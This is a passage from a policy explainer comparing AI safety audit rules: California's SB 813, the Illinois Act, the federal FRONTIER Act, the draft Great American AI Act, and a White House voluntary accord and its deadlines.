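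The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own rules while national and international standards were still being developed. Albergotti (2026) argued in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that such laws become outdated almost immediately and that oversight may be too expensive. He cited the example of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which used about $400,000 of AI computation that OpenAI paid for.

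The criticism that rules become outdated applies less to SB 813 than to a law that prescribes particular tests, since the working groups can revise their advice. The $400,000 cost is also small for the companies concerned, at less than a tenth of one percent of revenue even for a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million. A nonprofit assessor would find it much harder to pay, which makes it dependent on the company it is investigating.

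California may soon go beyond voluntary verification. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### Proposals and promises in Washington

A bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including this requirement. It was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

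Under the Great American AI Act, which is only a discussion draft, the federal government would license verification organisations and large developers would hire them to do audits, according to DLA Piper. Licensing would address the Malackowskis' complaint more directly than anything in the Illinois Act, because the government could withdraw the licence of an auditor who did poor work. Virginia has passed a law that only orders a study of such a system.

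A developer may satisfy much of the Illinois Act by complying instead with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated. To qualify, the federal rules must be substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones or stricter, and must include independent audits.

The White House has so far relied on promises. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with four commitments but no deadlines. The White House published dates on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

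| What each company should have done | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engaged an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announced its plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Convened an independent committee of its board to check compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

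The companies had four weeks to hire an auditor, whereas Illinois gave them almost 18 months. Their deadline for hiring the auditor is also a month before the deadline for their minimum standards. An auditor could use that month to plan the work and learn how the company operates, but would have little to check the company against.

The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor never delivered a report. The accord is also unlikely to excuse a company from the Illinois audit, because a voluntary promise does not require a company to be audited.
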